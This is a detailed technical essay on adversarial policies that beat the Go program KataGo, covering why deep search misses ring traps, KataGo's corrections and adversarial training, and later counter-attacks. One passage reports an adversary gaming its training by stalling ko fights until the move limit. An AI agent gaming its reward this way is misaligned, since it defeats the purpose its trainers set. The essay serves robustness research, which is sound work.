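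### Longer traps against deeper search

Pelrine found that in the games the finished adversary won against KataGo at ten million visits, the decisive mistake seemed to come longer before the capture than in the games at 1,600 visits. The more moves there are between the mistake and the capture, the further ahead a search has to look to see the loss.

To check this, Pelrine sampled 25 of the adversary's wins from each set and measured the moves-to-capture in each game, replacing one game that involved a very complicated triple ko. Measuring this took some judgement, because KataGo sometimes resigned before the capture and the adversary sometimes delayed a capture that KataGo could no longer prevent. He counted the moves in the fastest possible capture, plus any delaying moves KataGo had played. He included those delays because KataGo's search had given them weight, and left out other possible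 delays because many made no difference to the search.

The traps averaged 6.36 moves in the low-search games and 8.36 in the high-search games, with standard deviations of 2.87 and 2.69. A t-test gives p = 0.0143, so a difference this large would be unlikely if both sets had the same true average. Each set had only 25 games, so the size of the difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 3.6 moves. The low-search games included six three-move traps, while no high-search game had a trap shorter than five moves.

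Wang and colleagues think the adversary probably learned to prefer longer traps during its extra training against victims that searched heavily. This fits its training history, since it began winning often against 4,096 visits only once its traps grew longer. But the two sets differ in both the adversary and the victim, so the comparison can't show how much of the change comes from training.

Some of the difference could also come from selection. A KataGo with ten million visits may escape from short traps and lose only to long ones, so the adversary's wins would contain longer traps even if it had learned nothing new. The researchers argue that this effect can't be substantial because the adversary wins about three quarters of the games, but it might be. If KataGo escaped exactly the shortest quarter of the traps, and trap lengths roughly follow a bell curve with the spread of the first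 sample, removing that quarter would raise the average by about 1.2 moves, more than half of the observed difference. The true effect is probably smaller, since at a million visits most of the adversary's losses came from its own mistakes after it had closed the trap.

### A billion visits

The hardest test used the finished adversary. Wang and colleagues took five positions from random games that it had won against KataGo playing with a million visits. As before, each position was KataGo's last chance to win. They then gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move, a thousand times what it had used in the game and roughly a hundred times what programs typically use in computer tournaments. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five positions.

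Five positions are too few to give a precise failure rate, and the result is compatible with a billion visits failing in as few as 48% of such positions. The researchers also took all five from games that KataGo had lost, which excluded easier positions where a million visits were enough. But the adversary won 82% of its games against KataGo at a million visits, so hard positions like these aren't rare. At 3,000 visits per second, a billion visits would take almost four days for a single move.

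Wang and colleagues recommend search as a practical way to make KataGo more robust, since a feasible amount corrected most of the mistakes they examined. But they conclude that no feasible amount is enough to stop the attack. An unlimited search would never make a mistake because it would evaluate every line to the end, but the researchers don't expect more search alone to solve the problem without revolutionary progress in hardware.

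Tseng and colleagues later made this one of their three measures of robustness. A program has high inference-compute robustness if it can efficiently overcome a weakness by using more computation while it plays. Against KataGo networks that had trained against the attack, their adversaries also won less often as the victims searched more, but the strongest still won 56% and 42% of games against two such networks at 65,536 visits.

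## Why tree search did not correct the evaluator

KataGo's search normally corrects many of its network's mistakes. The Latest network plays like a weak professional without search, but with a few hundred visits per move it beats every human. Search helps because it averages many estimates and sometimes reaches positions that are easy to judge.

Averaging the value head's estimates reduces the error when the errors in different positions are unrelated. If each estimate is typically off by 0.10, the mean of $n$ estimates is off by about $0.10/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.01 after 100 visits and 0.001 after 10,000.

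When the search reaches the end of a game, it uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate. Reaching a capture is nearly as good, because once the stones have left the board, the network no longer has to estimate whether they were safe. The search therefore only has to look as far as the capture, which can come a hundred moves before the end of the game.

The ring attack makes the averaging useless and puts the capture out of reach.

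### An error that every position shares

Write the network's estimate at a position $y$ as the true value plus two kinds of error:

$$\hat V(y)=V(y)+b+\varepsilon(y)$$

The network's error at a position is the sum of $\varepsilon(y)$, which varies from one position to the next, and $b$, which is the same for all the positions under a move. Averaging over $n$ positions shrinks the $\varepsilon(y)$ part towards zero but leaves $b$ unchanged. After KataGo's decisive mistake in a ring game, its true chance of winning is close to 0 but the network puts it at about 0.99, so $b$ is nearly 1. The search's estimate therefore stays near 0.99 even after a million visits.

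Errors that are only partly shared also set a limit. If each estimate has a typical error $\sigma$ and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of the mean is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.10$ and $\rho = 0.25$, no amount of search brings this below 0.05.

Two positions a dozen moves deep in the search tree below a blunder usually differ by a few stones. Unless one of those moves captures the ring or connects it to safety, both positions still contain it, so the network makes the same mistake in evaluating them.

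An evaluation error can change the ranking of moves only if it affects some moves more than others. Here, the network's high estimate after the saving move is roughly correct, because that move makes the ring safe. The network overrates every other move because it still evaluates the ring as safe when the ring will die. KataGo may even rate the saving move slightly lower than a useful move elsewhere, since protecting a group already evaluated as safe appears to gain little.

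### How many visits reach the capture

KataGo can still find the right move if enough of its search reaches the capture, and the selection rule determines how many visits get there. When all the moves at a position have equal estimated values, the rule balances their exploration bonuses, so each move's share of the visits settles close to its prior. The values are roughly equal at the adversary's turns in KataGo's tree, because the network predicts a KataGo win whatever the adversary plays.

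In this idealised example with invented numbers, KataGo has spent a million visits on the positions below its blunder. To capture the ring, the adversary has to play three particular moves, and KataGo's policy head gives each of them a prior of 0.02. With KataGo's replies in between fixed, about 20,000 visits follow the adversary's correct first move, 400 also follow the correct second move, and 8 reach the capture. If the capture needed a fourth such move, the expected number of visits reaching it would drop to 0.16, so the search would probably miss it.

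The same arithmetic gives the number of visits at which the search should first reach the capture. Because the players alternate, a capture that needs $k$ adversary moves has a moves-to-capture of $2k-1$.

| Moves-to-capture | Adversary moves needed | Visits needed, priors of 2% | Visits needed, priors of 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2,500 | 160,000 |
| 5 | 3 | 125,000 | 64 million |
| 7 | 4 | 6.25 million | 25.6 billion |
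| 9 | 5 | 313 million | 10 trillion |

I included the last column because a prior of 2% is probably too high. KataGo typically needed between 100,000 and 250,000 visits to solve Pelrine's three-move traps. If the search only had to find the capture itself, those visit counts would imply priors of 0.2% to 0.3%.

Very low priors are not unusual for moves that KataGo overlooks. KataGo's own document on its search and training methods shows three blind spots of an older 40-block network, in which the correct move had a prior of 0.11%, 0.03% and 0.008%. A single move with a prior of 0.008% would get its first visit only after about 12,500 visits to other moves. The document explains that such a prior can persist because, if the search keeps undervaluing a tactic, the self-play data fills with games that avoid it, and the policy head learns to give the move almost no probability. The adversary's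 moves around a ring are good candidates for such low priors, since filling the liberties of a group that can't die is normally a waste of time.

The calculation does not fit all of the evidence. Pelrine's sample of games at 1,600 visits had an average moves-to-capture of more than six, so according to the table, most of those traps should be too deep for search to find in practice. Yet KataGo found a winning move with only 50,000 visits in five of ten positions from games at that level, so trap length is evidently not the only factor. The network sometimes changes its estimate before the capture, and a saving move may also get visits for ordinary reasons, such as capturing a few stones or joining two groups.

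### A small preference makes a large difference

The example assumed that all the adversary's moves look exactly equal. Suppose the correct move looks slightly worse for the adversary than the alternatives, by a gap of $\Delta$ in KataGo's estimated chance of winning. Setting the scores in the selection rule equal gives an approximate number of visits $n$ for a move with a small prior $p$, out of $N$ visits to the position:

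$$1+n\;\approx\;\frac{pN}{1+\Delta\sqrt{N}/\alpha}$$

When the search estimates that a move is as good as the others, the move's share of the visits equals its prior. If the estimate is lower, the move's visits eventually grow only with the square root of the total visits, $N$, because the search increasingly favors the moves it rates higher.

Suppose the gap is one percentage point, with $\alpha = 1$ and a prior of 0.02 as before. Of a million visits, about 1,800 follow the adversary's correct first move, about 25 follow the second, and probably none follow the third. With a billion visits, about five reach the third correct move and none reach a fourth. Under these assumptions, a thousand times more computation extends the search by one adversary move. This may partly explain why KataGo still failed when Wang's team gave it a billion visits.

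The gap can also favour the adversary's capturing line. If the network's confidence falls a little as the ring loses liberties, the selection rule sends extra visits down that line, and the search finds the capture far sooner than the table suggests. Such differences probably explain why KataGo solved some of Pelrine's positions with a few thousand visits and failed on others even with hundreds of thousands.

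### From finding the loss to changing the move

Reaching the capture once changes very little by itself, because the search judges a move by the mean of everything below it. Suppose the network rates positions after the blunder at 0.99 and positions after the saving move at 0.95. The order flips when a fraction $f$ of the visits below the blunder return a loss, where

$$0.99\,(1-f) < 0.95$$

This requires $f$ to be slightly more than 4%, so if a search makes a million visits below the blunder, about 40,000 of them have to end in the capture. Eight visits ending in the capture would lower the mean by less than 0.00001.

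The selection rule does speed this up. At the adversary's turns, the search favors moves with low values for KataGo, so a line that has just returned a loss gets more visits. If KataGo's replies really were fixed, the search in the example would reach the capture after about 125,000 visits and could then quickly collect the 5,300 or so losing visits needed to flip the order. Nearly all of the visits would go to finding the capture.

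The delay can become long, though, because KataGo's replies are not fixed. When one reply loses the ring, its mean value falls and the search switches to another, which the network still rates at 0.99. That reply loses too, but the search has to reach the capture again to detect this. If KataGo had ten plausible replies at each of its two turns before the capture, the search might have to refute up to 100 lines, and the 125,000 visits in the example would rise to as many as 12.5 million.

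Some of those replies also delay the capture. KataGo's methods document describes the horizon effect, in which a losing program plays pointless or harmful moves that only postpone the loss. Programs like KataGo learn such moves through self-play. In a ring position, KataGo might threaten to capture a few stones elsewhere, and the adversary has to answer before continuing. Each exchange puts two more moves before the capture without changing the outcome.

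Even if the search comes to rate the saving move above the blunder, it may do so too late to change the move played. KataGo's textbook rule picks a move according to its number of visits, not its mean value. If the blunder already has 600,000 of a million visits when the search finds the loss, the saving move can get at most 400,000, and the blunder remains the more likely choice. Under this rule, the search has to find the loss in roughly its first half. The real program softens the rule by also comparing cautious lower estimates of each move's value, so it can sometimes choose a better move that has fewer visits.

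### The adversary looks for what the search can't reach

Many rings in ordinary games probably cause KataGo no trouble, either because they are safe for other reasons or because the danger is close enough for the search to find. The rings in the adversary's games are not a random sample, because its training rewarded wins and so taught it to avoid traps that the victim's search could detect.

The curriculum strengthened this pressure. Each time it doubled the victim's visits, traps that had only just worked began to fail. Training against a victim that searched heavily left the adversary with the positions that such a victim misplays, without any explicit instruction to hide the capture beyond a certain depth.

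The adversary can do this without a deep search because its policy head has learned which moves build the trap. Suppose it gives each of the three capturing moves a prior of 0.5, and the victim's replies are again fixed. Then 75 of the adversary's 600 visits reach the capture, compared with eight of KataGo's million.

The trap lengths that Pelrine measured allow a rough check of this account. KataGo's search was 6,250 times larger in the games at ten million visits than in those at 1,600. If each further adversary move takes 50 times as many visits to search, the adversary would need traps about 4.5 moves longer to stay out of reach. If each takes 400 times as many, as priors of 0.25% imply, about three moves would be enough. The measured difference was 2.0 moves, with an interval of 0.4 to 3.6, which fits the 0.25% priors better. This comparison assumes that the shorter traps were only just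 long enough for 1,600 visits, and the adversary may have left some margin.

### What the theory of tree search guarantees

Monte Carlo tree search has a well-known guarantee. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced a version called UCT in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006). UCT chooses the move with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n(c)}}$$

where $n(c)$ is the number of visits to the move, $N$ is the number of visits to the position and $C$ is a constant. They proved that the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root goes to zero as the number of visits grows. Their proof assumes that each simulation returns a reward from the real problem. KataGo's simulations usually return a network's opinion instead, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

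A weaker version of the guarantee holds. KataGo's exploration bonus keeps growing for any move the search rarely visits, so the number of visits to every move with a prior above zero grows without limit. Superko also makes the number of possible games finite, so an endless search would reach finished games in every line, and their results would outnumber the network's estimates. Wang and colleagues rely on this when they write that search leads to robustness in the limit, but the guarantee gives no useful bound on how long the search would need to run.

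*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos, 2007) describes a simple problem in which UCT takes an extremely long time to find the best outcome. A player makes up to $D$ choices between stopping and going on. Stopping at once earns a reward of almost 1, each later stop earns a little less, and stopping at the last choice earns nothing. A player who never stops gets the full reward of 1. Because the rewards for stopping get steadily worse down the chain, UCT makes most of its visits near the top.

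The required number of visits grows this fast because the search rarely revisits a move that looks worse. Under UCT, the visits to such a move grow only with the logarithm of the total, so each extra step down the chain makes the required total exponential in the previous one. Under KataGo's rule, they grow with the square root of the total, so each extra step roughly squares the required total. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects the earlier proofs and extends the result to AlphaGo's selection rule, for which the lower bound is doubly exponential in the depth, roughly $2^{2^{D}}$.

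The chain resembles the adversary's side of KataGo's search tree in a ring trap. The adversary's moves give away territory and look useless or worse until the last one wins the game. But the bound describes a worst case in which every step looks clearly bad. In a ring game the network already rates the adversary's chances near zero, so none of its moves can look much worse than the others. The table above, where each extra move multiplies the search needed by a constant, is probably more accurate for short traps, and the square-root effect matters more as the search grows.

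Raghuram Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman studied search traps in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010). A search trap is a position where a player has a move that lets the opponent force a win within a few turns. They found such traps throughout chess, even in grandmaster games, and reported that UCT missed them, while an ordinary exhaustive search found them. They thought shallow traps were unlikely in Go and suggested this as a reason for UCT's success there.

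For ordinary games of Go, they were probably right. The cyclic-adversary wins by creating the situations they considered unlikely. Pelrine's three-move traps are shallow enough for a classical search to find by counting captured stones. With about 250 legal moves per turn and perfect pruning, searching KataGo's move and the next three turns would mean examining about 125,000 positions. KataGo missed one of these traps with a million visits. Returning to exhaustive search would still be impractical, because a nine-move trap would require examining about two trillion positions even with perfect pruning.

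Averaging also makes a search much less sensitive to one bad estimate. In the late 1970s Dana Nau discovered game trees in which looking further ahead makes a program play worse, a phenomenon that became known as minimax pathology. An exhaustive minimax search gives each position the value of its best reply, so a single overestimated reply can make a losing position look winning. Suppose KataGo has 40 replies, all of which lose, and the evaluator independently mistakes each one for a win 5% of the time. The chance that at least one reply looks winning is $1-0.95^{40}$, or about 87%.

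Chess programs don't suffer from this in practice, and researchers have given several reasons. Nau suggested that neighbouring positions are similar, so their values depend on each other. Judea Pearl, in *On the Nature of Pathology in Game Searching* (1983), suggested that the game ends early in some positions, which gives the search an answer it can be sure of.

Neither of these explanations helps KataGo in ring positions. Neighbouring positions all have the same error because they are so similar. Captures give certain answers early, but the selection rule rarely reaches them. Still, the pathology doesn't seem to occur, since more search usually led to better moves in the positions that Pelrine tested.

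If the search backed up the best value for the player to move instead of the mean, it would correct the evaluation faster at the adversary's turns, because a single discovered loss for KataGo would immediately determine the position's value. At KataGo's turns it could slow the correction, because a single reply that the network still rates at 0.99 would hide the losses found below all the others.

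### KataGo's own corrections

KataGo's developers have added several methods meant to correct the network during a search. KataGo's methods document reports how much each one improves ordinary play. Their effect on ring positions has to be inferred from how they work.

The method closest to the problem is subtree value bias correction, which dates from late 2020. It starts from the observation that a network often misjudges the same local tactic in many branches of one search. For each position $y$ that the search has explored further, KataGo compares the network's original estimate $\hat V(y)$ with the average that the search has found below it:

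$$e(y)=\hat V(y)-\frac{\sum_c S(c)\,\bar V(c)}{\sum_c S(c)}$$

Here $c$ runs over the positions one move on from $y$, with visit counts $S(c)$ and mean values $\bar V(c)$. KataGo then groups positions that look alike locally. Two positions belong to the same group if the same player made the last move, the last two moves were at the same points, and the five-by-five area around the last move matches, including which stones there are in atari. Any ko ban also has to match. Within each group $B$, KataGo averages the errors, giving more weight to positions with a larger number $m(y)$ of visits below them:

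$$\bar e(B)=\frac{\sum_{y\in B} m(y)^{0.8}\,e(y)}{\sum_{y\in B} m(y)^{0.8}}$$

Finally, it subtracts 35% of this average from the network's estimate at every position in the group. The developers measured a gain of 30 to 60 Elo.

The method could help with rings once the search has found a capture. Suppose the network rates a position at 0.99, but 1,000 visits below it average 0.10, an error of 0.89. If that position were the only one in its group of similar positions, KataGo would lower its estimate for other positions like it by 0.31, to 0.68, well below the 0.95 of the saving move. If the group also held 100 positions with ten visits each and no visible error, the correction would shrink to 0.09 and the estimate would be 0.90.

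The correction plays no part in finding the first capture. It also groups moves by local pattern, so a move on the far side of the board and a move next to the ring belong to different groups, even though both leave the ring equally dead. The method therefore works best for small repeated tactics, whereas the ring error spans the whole board. According to KataGo's release notes, version 1.16.4 (October 2025) stopped applying the correction after a pass, because a pass has no local pattern to compare.

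Uncertainty weighting, introduced in June 2021, might even make rings harder to detect. The network predicts how much its current estimate will differ from the search's results over the next few turns, about six on a full-size board. KataGo gives less weight to visits that end in positions with high predicted uncertainty and more to visits that end in positions with low uncertainty. In most games this works as intended, with uncertainty rising during a fight and falling once the fight is settled.

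The network learns to predict its own uncertainty from KataGo's searches. If the network and the search both overrate a ring for the next six turns, their evaluations agree, and the network learns to report low uncertainty in such positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search gives these misjudged positions a weight of 2 and gives the messy positions where the ring's danger has become visible a weight of 0.5. The share of visits that must return a loss before the ranking of the moves flips then rises from 4% to about 14%. The real weights could differ greatly, because large rings were so rare in the training data that the network's stated uncertainty there could be almost anything.

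KataGo also explores more widely when the values returned by its search vary a lot, because it multiplies the exploration constant $\alpha$ by roughly the square root of their variance. Below a ring blunder, nearly every visit returns the same high value, so the variance is small and the search narrows. In the formula above, with a gap of one percentage point, cutting $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.2 reduces the visits to the adversary's correct first move from about 1,800 to 400 in a million. When the search finds a loss, the variance jumps and exploration widens again, which should help KataGo recover. Together with uncertainty weighting, this method made KataGo about 75 Elo stronger than the previous release, or about 50 Elo stronger than that release with its best exploration constant.

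The most promising of these methods is the optimistic policy, which KataGo's main networks have included since June 2023. This second policy head trains mostly on positions where the player to move did far better over the next few turns than the network predicted. Those positions get full weight in training, while positions where the result matched the prediction get only about 2%. KataGo uses this head for both sides during a search, so the search explores moves for each player that would work if the network's judgement were wrong. The developers report a gain of 40 to 90 Elo.

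A method that raises the priors of surprising moves changes the most important number in the calculation. Raising the priors of three moves leading to the capture from 0.02 to 0.06 each would send 27 times as many visits to the capture. But the policy head can only learn to raise them from training games in which a player captures a ring, and the attacks by Tseng and colleagues still worked against KataGo networks from after June 2023.

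The evaluation cache in version 1.16.4 helps mainly with reviewing games. KataGo stores its evaluations of positions that have received more than a set number of visits. According to lightvector in *Eval cache*, these stay in memory for as long as the program runs and influence later searches. The cache is off by default. With it on, a person reviewing a lost game can step forward until KataGo sees that its ring is dead, then step back to the mistake, where KataGo is now much more likely to find the saving move. In a live game, by the time KataGo discovers the loss, it is usually too late to play the move that would have prevented it.

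### Proving that a group lives

Another approach replaces the estimate with a proof. Programs can find exact solutions to some life-and-death problems, which ask whether a particular group can survive. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines solvers that search until the group either dies or becomes unconditionally alive, the same idea as KataGo's pass-alive groups.

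These solvers avoid much of the repeated work that slows down KataGo. When a solver proves that a group lives, it works out the relevance zone, the part of the board on which the proof depends. Moves outside the zone can't affect the result, so the solver treats them as passes. It can also store the pattern of stones inside the zone and reuse the proof whenever the same pattern appears, whatever the rest of the board looks like. KataGo evaluates each of those boards separately and repeats its error each time.

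An older method had solved 11 of 106 problems from a well-known book by the professional Cho Chikun. A relevance-zone solver solved 68 of them within five minutes each, enough time for about 200,000 positions on a single graphics card from 2017. Adding a table of reusable patterns raised this to 83. The table also made the solver 4.74 times faster on the 83 problems that both versions eventually solved.

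The solvers use a small neural network to guide their search, and it makes errors that look much like KataGo's. One problem depends on a rare tactic in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures in return. The network rated a position in this problem at 0.99 for White, on a scale from −1 to 1, although Black wins. In another problem it rated a position at 0.99 for Black when White was winning. The search reversed both evaluations, and in the second problem the estimate for Black ended at −0.95. The solver with the pattern table needed 46,557 positions for the first problem and 22,992 for the second. Shih and colleagues suggest that such tactics are too rare in the training data, much as Wu suggests for large rings.

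A search of moderate size can sometimes overcome a confident error in the evaluator. The solver has a narrow goal and a small area to search, and every line ends in a certain answer, usually within a few dozen moves. KataGo has to search for a win in the whole game, and most of its lines end in an estimate.

An exact solver could help KataGo in ring positions by checking whether the ring lives after a candidate move. KataGo could then prefer a move proven to keep the ring alive to one that merely looks good, and the solver would not have to prove that the ring is dead. Shih and colleagues tested book problems, not rings, and a ring with an enemy group inside and a wall outside would probably need a much larger zone. Even on the book problems, their solver failed on 23 of 106 within the time limit.

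Computing time is a practical obstacle too. At 3,000 visits per second, five minutes would give KataGo 900,000 visits, and 500,000 were enough to solve eight of Pelrine's ten positions. A solver would therefore be worth the time only if it handled the longer traps, where extra visits do little. KataGo could save time by running the solver only on large groups that aren't yet pass-alive and have lost most of their liberties, but in a long trap the last chance to save the ring may come before that.

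## KataGo's adversarial training and the attacks that broke it

In mid-December 2022 David Wu added ring positions to KataGo's public training run. His method, positional adversarial training, starts some self-play games from stored positions where the attack is already under way, instead of from an empty board. If the network rates a ring as safe and the ring dies, training corrects the value head on a kind of position that ordinary games almost never produce.

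KataGo already used this technique for other rare positions, such as variations of the Flying Dagger. By the end of 2023, about 14% of its self-play games began from stored positions of all kinds. Wu picked the ring positions by hand from games that Wang and colleagues had collected while training and testing the cyclic-adversary, and at first only about 0.08% of self-play games began from them. He wrote at the time that "we'll see if that tiny rate has any effect". Online players then found other ring configurations that KataGo misjudged. These were added to the collection, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

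Wu also spent several hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties, or with different numbers of eyes that look false but are real. A network trained only on dying rings might have wrongly learned to rate every ring as dead.

The training worked against the attack it was built for. The cyclic-adversary had won all 50 games against the last network from before the change, which played with 200 visits per move. Against a network from May 2023, it won 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) when KataGo didn't search and none of 400 when KataGo used 1,600 visits. KataGo's 18-block, 40-block and 60-block networks improved at similar rates for the amount of data they had trained on. The improvement was slow, taking several hundred million training steps.

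These results only measure how KataGo does against a frozen opponent that kept building the kind of ring that had worked on Latest, whereas a real attacker could train again.

### The 2023 counter-attack

Wang and colleagues resumed the cyclic-adversary's training, this time against networks that had trained on rings. They started with a slightly older 60-block network and raised its search in steps from 32 to 1,600 visits. They then switched to the May 2023 network and raised its search from 32 to 2,048 visits. The extra training took 1,155 V100 GPU-days, about half what the original adversary had needed. Two crashes wasted some of that compute, and the researchers stopped for a conference deadline while the win rate still seemed to be rising.

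The fine-tuned adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40 (17.5%), though with so few games the true rate could be between about 7% and 33%. It still captured rings, but in the sample game the researchers show, the ring was in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

The adversary lost some of its old skill as it learned the new one. Its win rate against Latest at 4,096 visits fell from 97.3% to 55.8%.

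### A narrower ring

By December 2023, KataGo's main network had a new 18-block design and had trained on about 3.3 times as much data as the May network, counting from when ring positions were added. Tseng and colleagues attacked it with the continuous-adversary, which began as the fine-tuned adversary from 2023. Its first opponent was an August 2023 network without search, which they kept replacing with KataGo's newest checkpoint over several months.

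At first the adversary did much better in training than in tests because it trained against KataGo with its self-play settings, which are much weaker than its match settings. The researchers fixed this by turning on two match features for the victim during training, the optimistic policy and the rule that compares cautious estimates of each move's value.

After 1,098 more GPU-days of training, the continuous-adversary won 91% of its games against the December network at 512 visits, 65% at 4,096 and 27% at 65,536. It almost always built the same pattern of stones inside the ring, whereas the original cyclic-adversary varied its patterns. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's adversarial training had made many of the other patterns ineffective.

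The project website's *Positional adversarial training* page shows ten randomly chosen games at 65,536 visits. The adversary won three by 115.5 to 133.5 points and lost seven by 183.5 to 281.5 points. In one of the adversary's wins, KataGo had loosely surrounded the inner group by move 98. KataGo's last chance to save this ring came at move 210, and the adversary captured it at move 217.

### Giving away two stones

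The gift-adversary, the other attack on the December 2023 network, doesn't use rings. Tseng and colleagues trained it from an early checkpoint of the cyclic-adversary, the first that could beat Latest without search. At that stage the cyclic-adversary was attacking large groups of any shape, and the researchers hoped that starting there would lead to a new attack.

The gift-adversary first learned to exploit the training setup. Games stopped after 900 moves, and the program then scored the board as it stood, so the adversary could be ahead at that point in a game it would eventually lose. It dragged out ko fights until 59% of its games reached the limit. The researchers started counting such games as losses, which cut the share to 22%. They then penalized these games more than the heaviest possible ordinary defeat, and the stalling stopped.

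After 1,697 GPU-days of this training, the gift-adversary won 91% of its games against the December network at 512 visits. It wins by getting KataGo to give it two stones without getting anything in return. This invented position shows the top of a nine-by-nine board, where KataGo is White and moves next.

```
    A B C D E F G H J
9   . X . O . O . . .
8   X X X X O O . . .
7   O O O O O . . . .
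6   . . . . . . . . .
```

Black's five stones are dead. They have one eye at A9, and they can't make another at C9 while White has a stone at D9. Black can't capture that stone, because a black stone at E9 would have no liberties, and one at C9 would leave the whole group with one liberty, at A9, where White would capture it. White can safely ignore the corner or connect at E9.

Suppose White plays C9 instead. This threatens to capture at A9, but Black first plays E9 and captures both white stones. The new black stone at E9 has one liberty, at D9. If White captured it there, the board would have a white stone at D9 and nothing at C9 or E9, as it did before White played C9. Positional superko forbids this, so White has to play somewhere else. Black then plays D9 and has two eyes, at A9 and C9. The nine points in the corner now belong to Black instead of White, a swing of 18 points.

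Go players call this sending two, returning one. Even under rules that allow the recapture, White gains nothing, because the board returns to its earlier position with Black to move, as if White had passed. Positional superko bans the recapture, which brings a dead group back to life. White can only avoid this by making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer, which changes the board and makes the recapture legal. The attacker therefore has to leave White few such threats.

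By move 24 of the website's first sample game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first gave away two stones at move 206, when this was harmless, and did so several more times in two parts of the board. At move 263 the adversary made an eye for its dead group at the top. KataGo's next gift there, at move 344, let the adversary capture two stones and then make a second eye. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it lost the game by repeating the mistake on the left side at move 366. Gift wins have smaller margins than ring wins. The adversary won nine of the ten sample games, and the median margin was 38.5 points.

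KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network's input marks the moves that superko forbids when they come up in the search, so it had all the information it needed. The gift-adversary fails against deeper search, with its win rate falling sharply above 1,024 visits, because the danger appears within a few moves of the gift and the attacker can't delay it. In a ring game, the attacker can put many more moves between the mistake and the capture.

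The gift-adversary used more search than its victim, 600 visits against 512, but that doesn't explain its wins. Tseng and colleagues reduced the search of three adversaries that work only against low-visit victims, including this one. With no search at all, the adversaries still won between 13% and 29% of their games against victims using 512 visits.

The weakness is probably older than the December network. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge the positions the gift-adversary creates. The gift-adversary won no games against Latest, even when Latest used only 4 visits, but Wu thought this was because the adversary had specialised in steering one network into those positions.

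### A bigger ring

After Tseng and colleagues disclosed the continuous-adversary and gift-adversary attacks, Wu added positions from both to the training run in February 2024. By May, the continuous-adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift-adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits. KataGo had taken longer to recover from the cyclic-adversary the first time.

The researchers then further trained the fine-tuned adversary from 2023 against the May 2024 network. The new version, the big-adversary, started against 16 visits and worked up to 1,024. Its training took 293 GPU-days, about a quarter of what the continuous-adversary had used. It won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The researchers stopped the run while its win rate was still rising, because training against more search was requiring too much compute.

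The big-adversary builds a wide, oblong ring. It starts with stones spread loosely towards the centre and works slowly, mixing moves around the future ring with moves on the other side of the board. It connects its surrounding stones to give them plenty of liberties, which makes them harder to capture when KataGo reacts. In one sample game, KataGo made the decisive mistake at move 198, when it completed the ring.

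| KataGo network | Adversary | New training, GPU-days | All adversary training, as a share of the network's own | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | fine-tuned cyclic-adversary | 1,155 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | gift-adversary | 1,697 | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| December 2023 | continuous-adversary | 1,098 | 13% | 91% at 512, 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
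| May 2024 | big-adversary | 293 | 9% | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |

The fourth column includes all the compute used to train each adversary, as well as the compute for the earlier adversary it started from. It uses Tseng and colleagues' estimates of KataGo's training compute, which are higher than the first paper's. Tseng and colleagues estimate 21,681 GPU-days for Latest instead of 15,881, mainly because they account for the heavier search in the volunteers' games.

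### Where the 92% comes from

At the start of the published version of the paper, Tseng and colleagues give a different figure. They write that fine-tuning raised the original adversary's win rate against the defended KataGo from 0% back to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence. They don't specify there which network it played or how many visits that network used.

Judging by training compute, the 92% almost certainly refers to the big-adversary against the May 2024 network. The big-adversary's training totals 3,671 GPU-days, or 1,448 after subtracting the 2,223 spent on the original cyclic-adversary. That is 7.9% of the 18,412 GPU-days KataGo used for its own training between the last network without ring positions and the May 2024 network. The same calculation for the continuous-adversary gives about 22%.

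The headline win rate is most likely for KataGo at 512 visits. The number of visits must be below 4,096, because the big-adversary wins only 75% at that setting. An earlier version of the paper reported 91% for 19% of the compute, which matches the continuous-adversary's win rate against the December network at 512 visits. If the headline figure is for 512 visits, it describes KataGo at a setting that is superhuman but well below what a serious user would choose. In that case, the 56% win rate at 65,536 visits is the better guide to how the attack does against a strong opponent.

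The 8% figure also exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because it counts all of KataGo's training since December 2022 as "the defence", and well over 99% of those games had nothing to do with rings. If 0.3% of the games started from ring positions, and those games took as much compute as the others, they used about 55 GPU-days. The attack used about 26 times that. This comparison understates the compute the defence needed, because the ring games only helped as part of a long run that kept the network strong, but KataGo's developers would have done that run anyway. However, an attacker who already had the 2023 adversary needed only the 293 GPU-days.

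### Beating the defended networks by hand

Kellin Pelrine studied the new adversaries' games and then beat the December 2023 network with each of the three methods, without computer help during play.

The gift attack was the easiest to set up, but it was also the hardest to make work against search. He won with it in March 2024 against KataGo playing without search. A gift usually revives only one group, so he had to keep the score close enough for that to matter. He prepared three places where KataGo might give stones away, and it did so at two of them. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never gave the stones away. He thinks the attack works against search only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but searches too little nearby to detect what follows. An adversary that can query the network may be able to find positions that meet both conditions, but a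 person can't tell which positions do.

Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat KataGo at 512 visits with the continuous-adversary's method. He carefully copied the shape inside the ring, but KataGo kept responding to the danger in time. In the game he won, in May 2024, he hid the last threat behind another one by playing a move that threatened to cut off the tail of KataGo's group and also filled a liberty of the ring. KataGo let the tail go and missed its last chance to save the ring. It makes the same mistake at the critical move with 4,096 visits. The continuous-adversary doesn't seem to use this trick, so it may be exploiting a subtler blind spot that Pelrine couldn't identify from its games.

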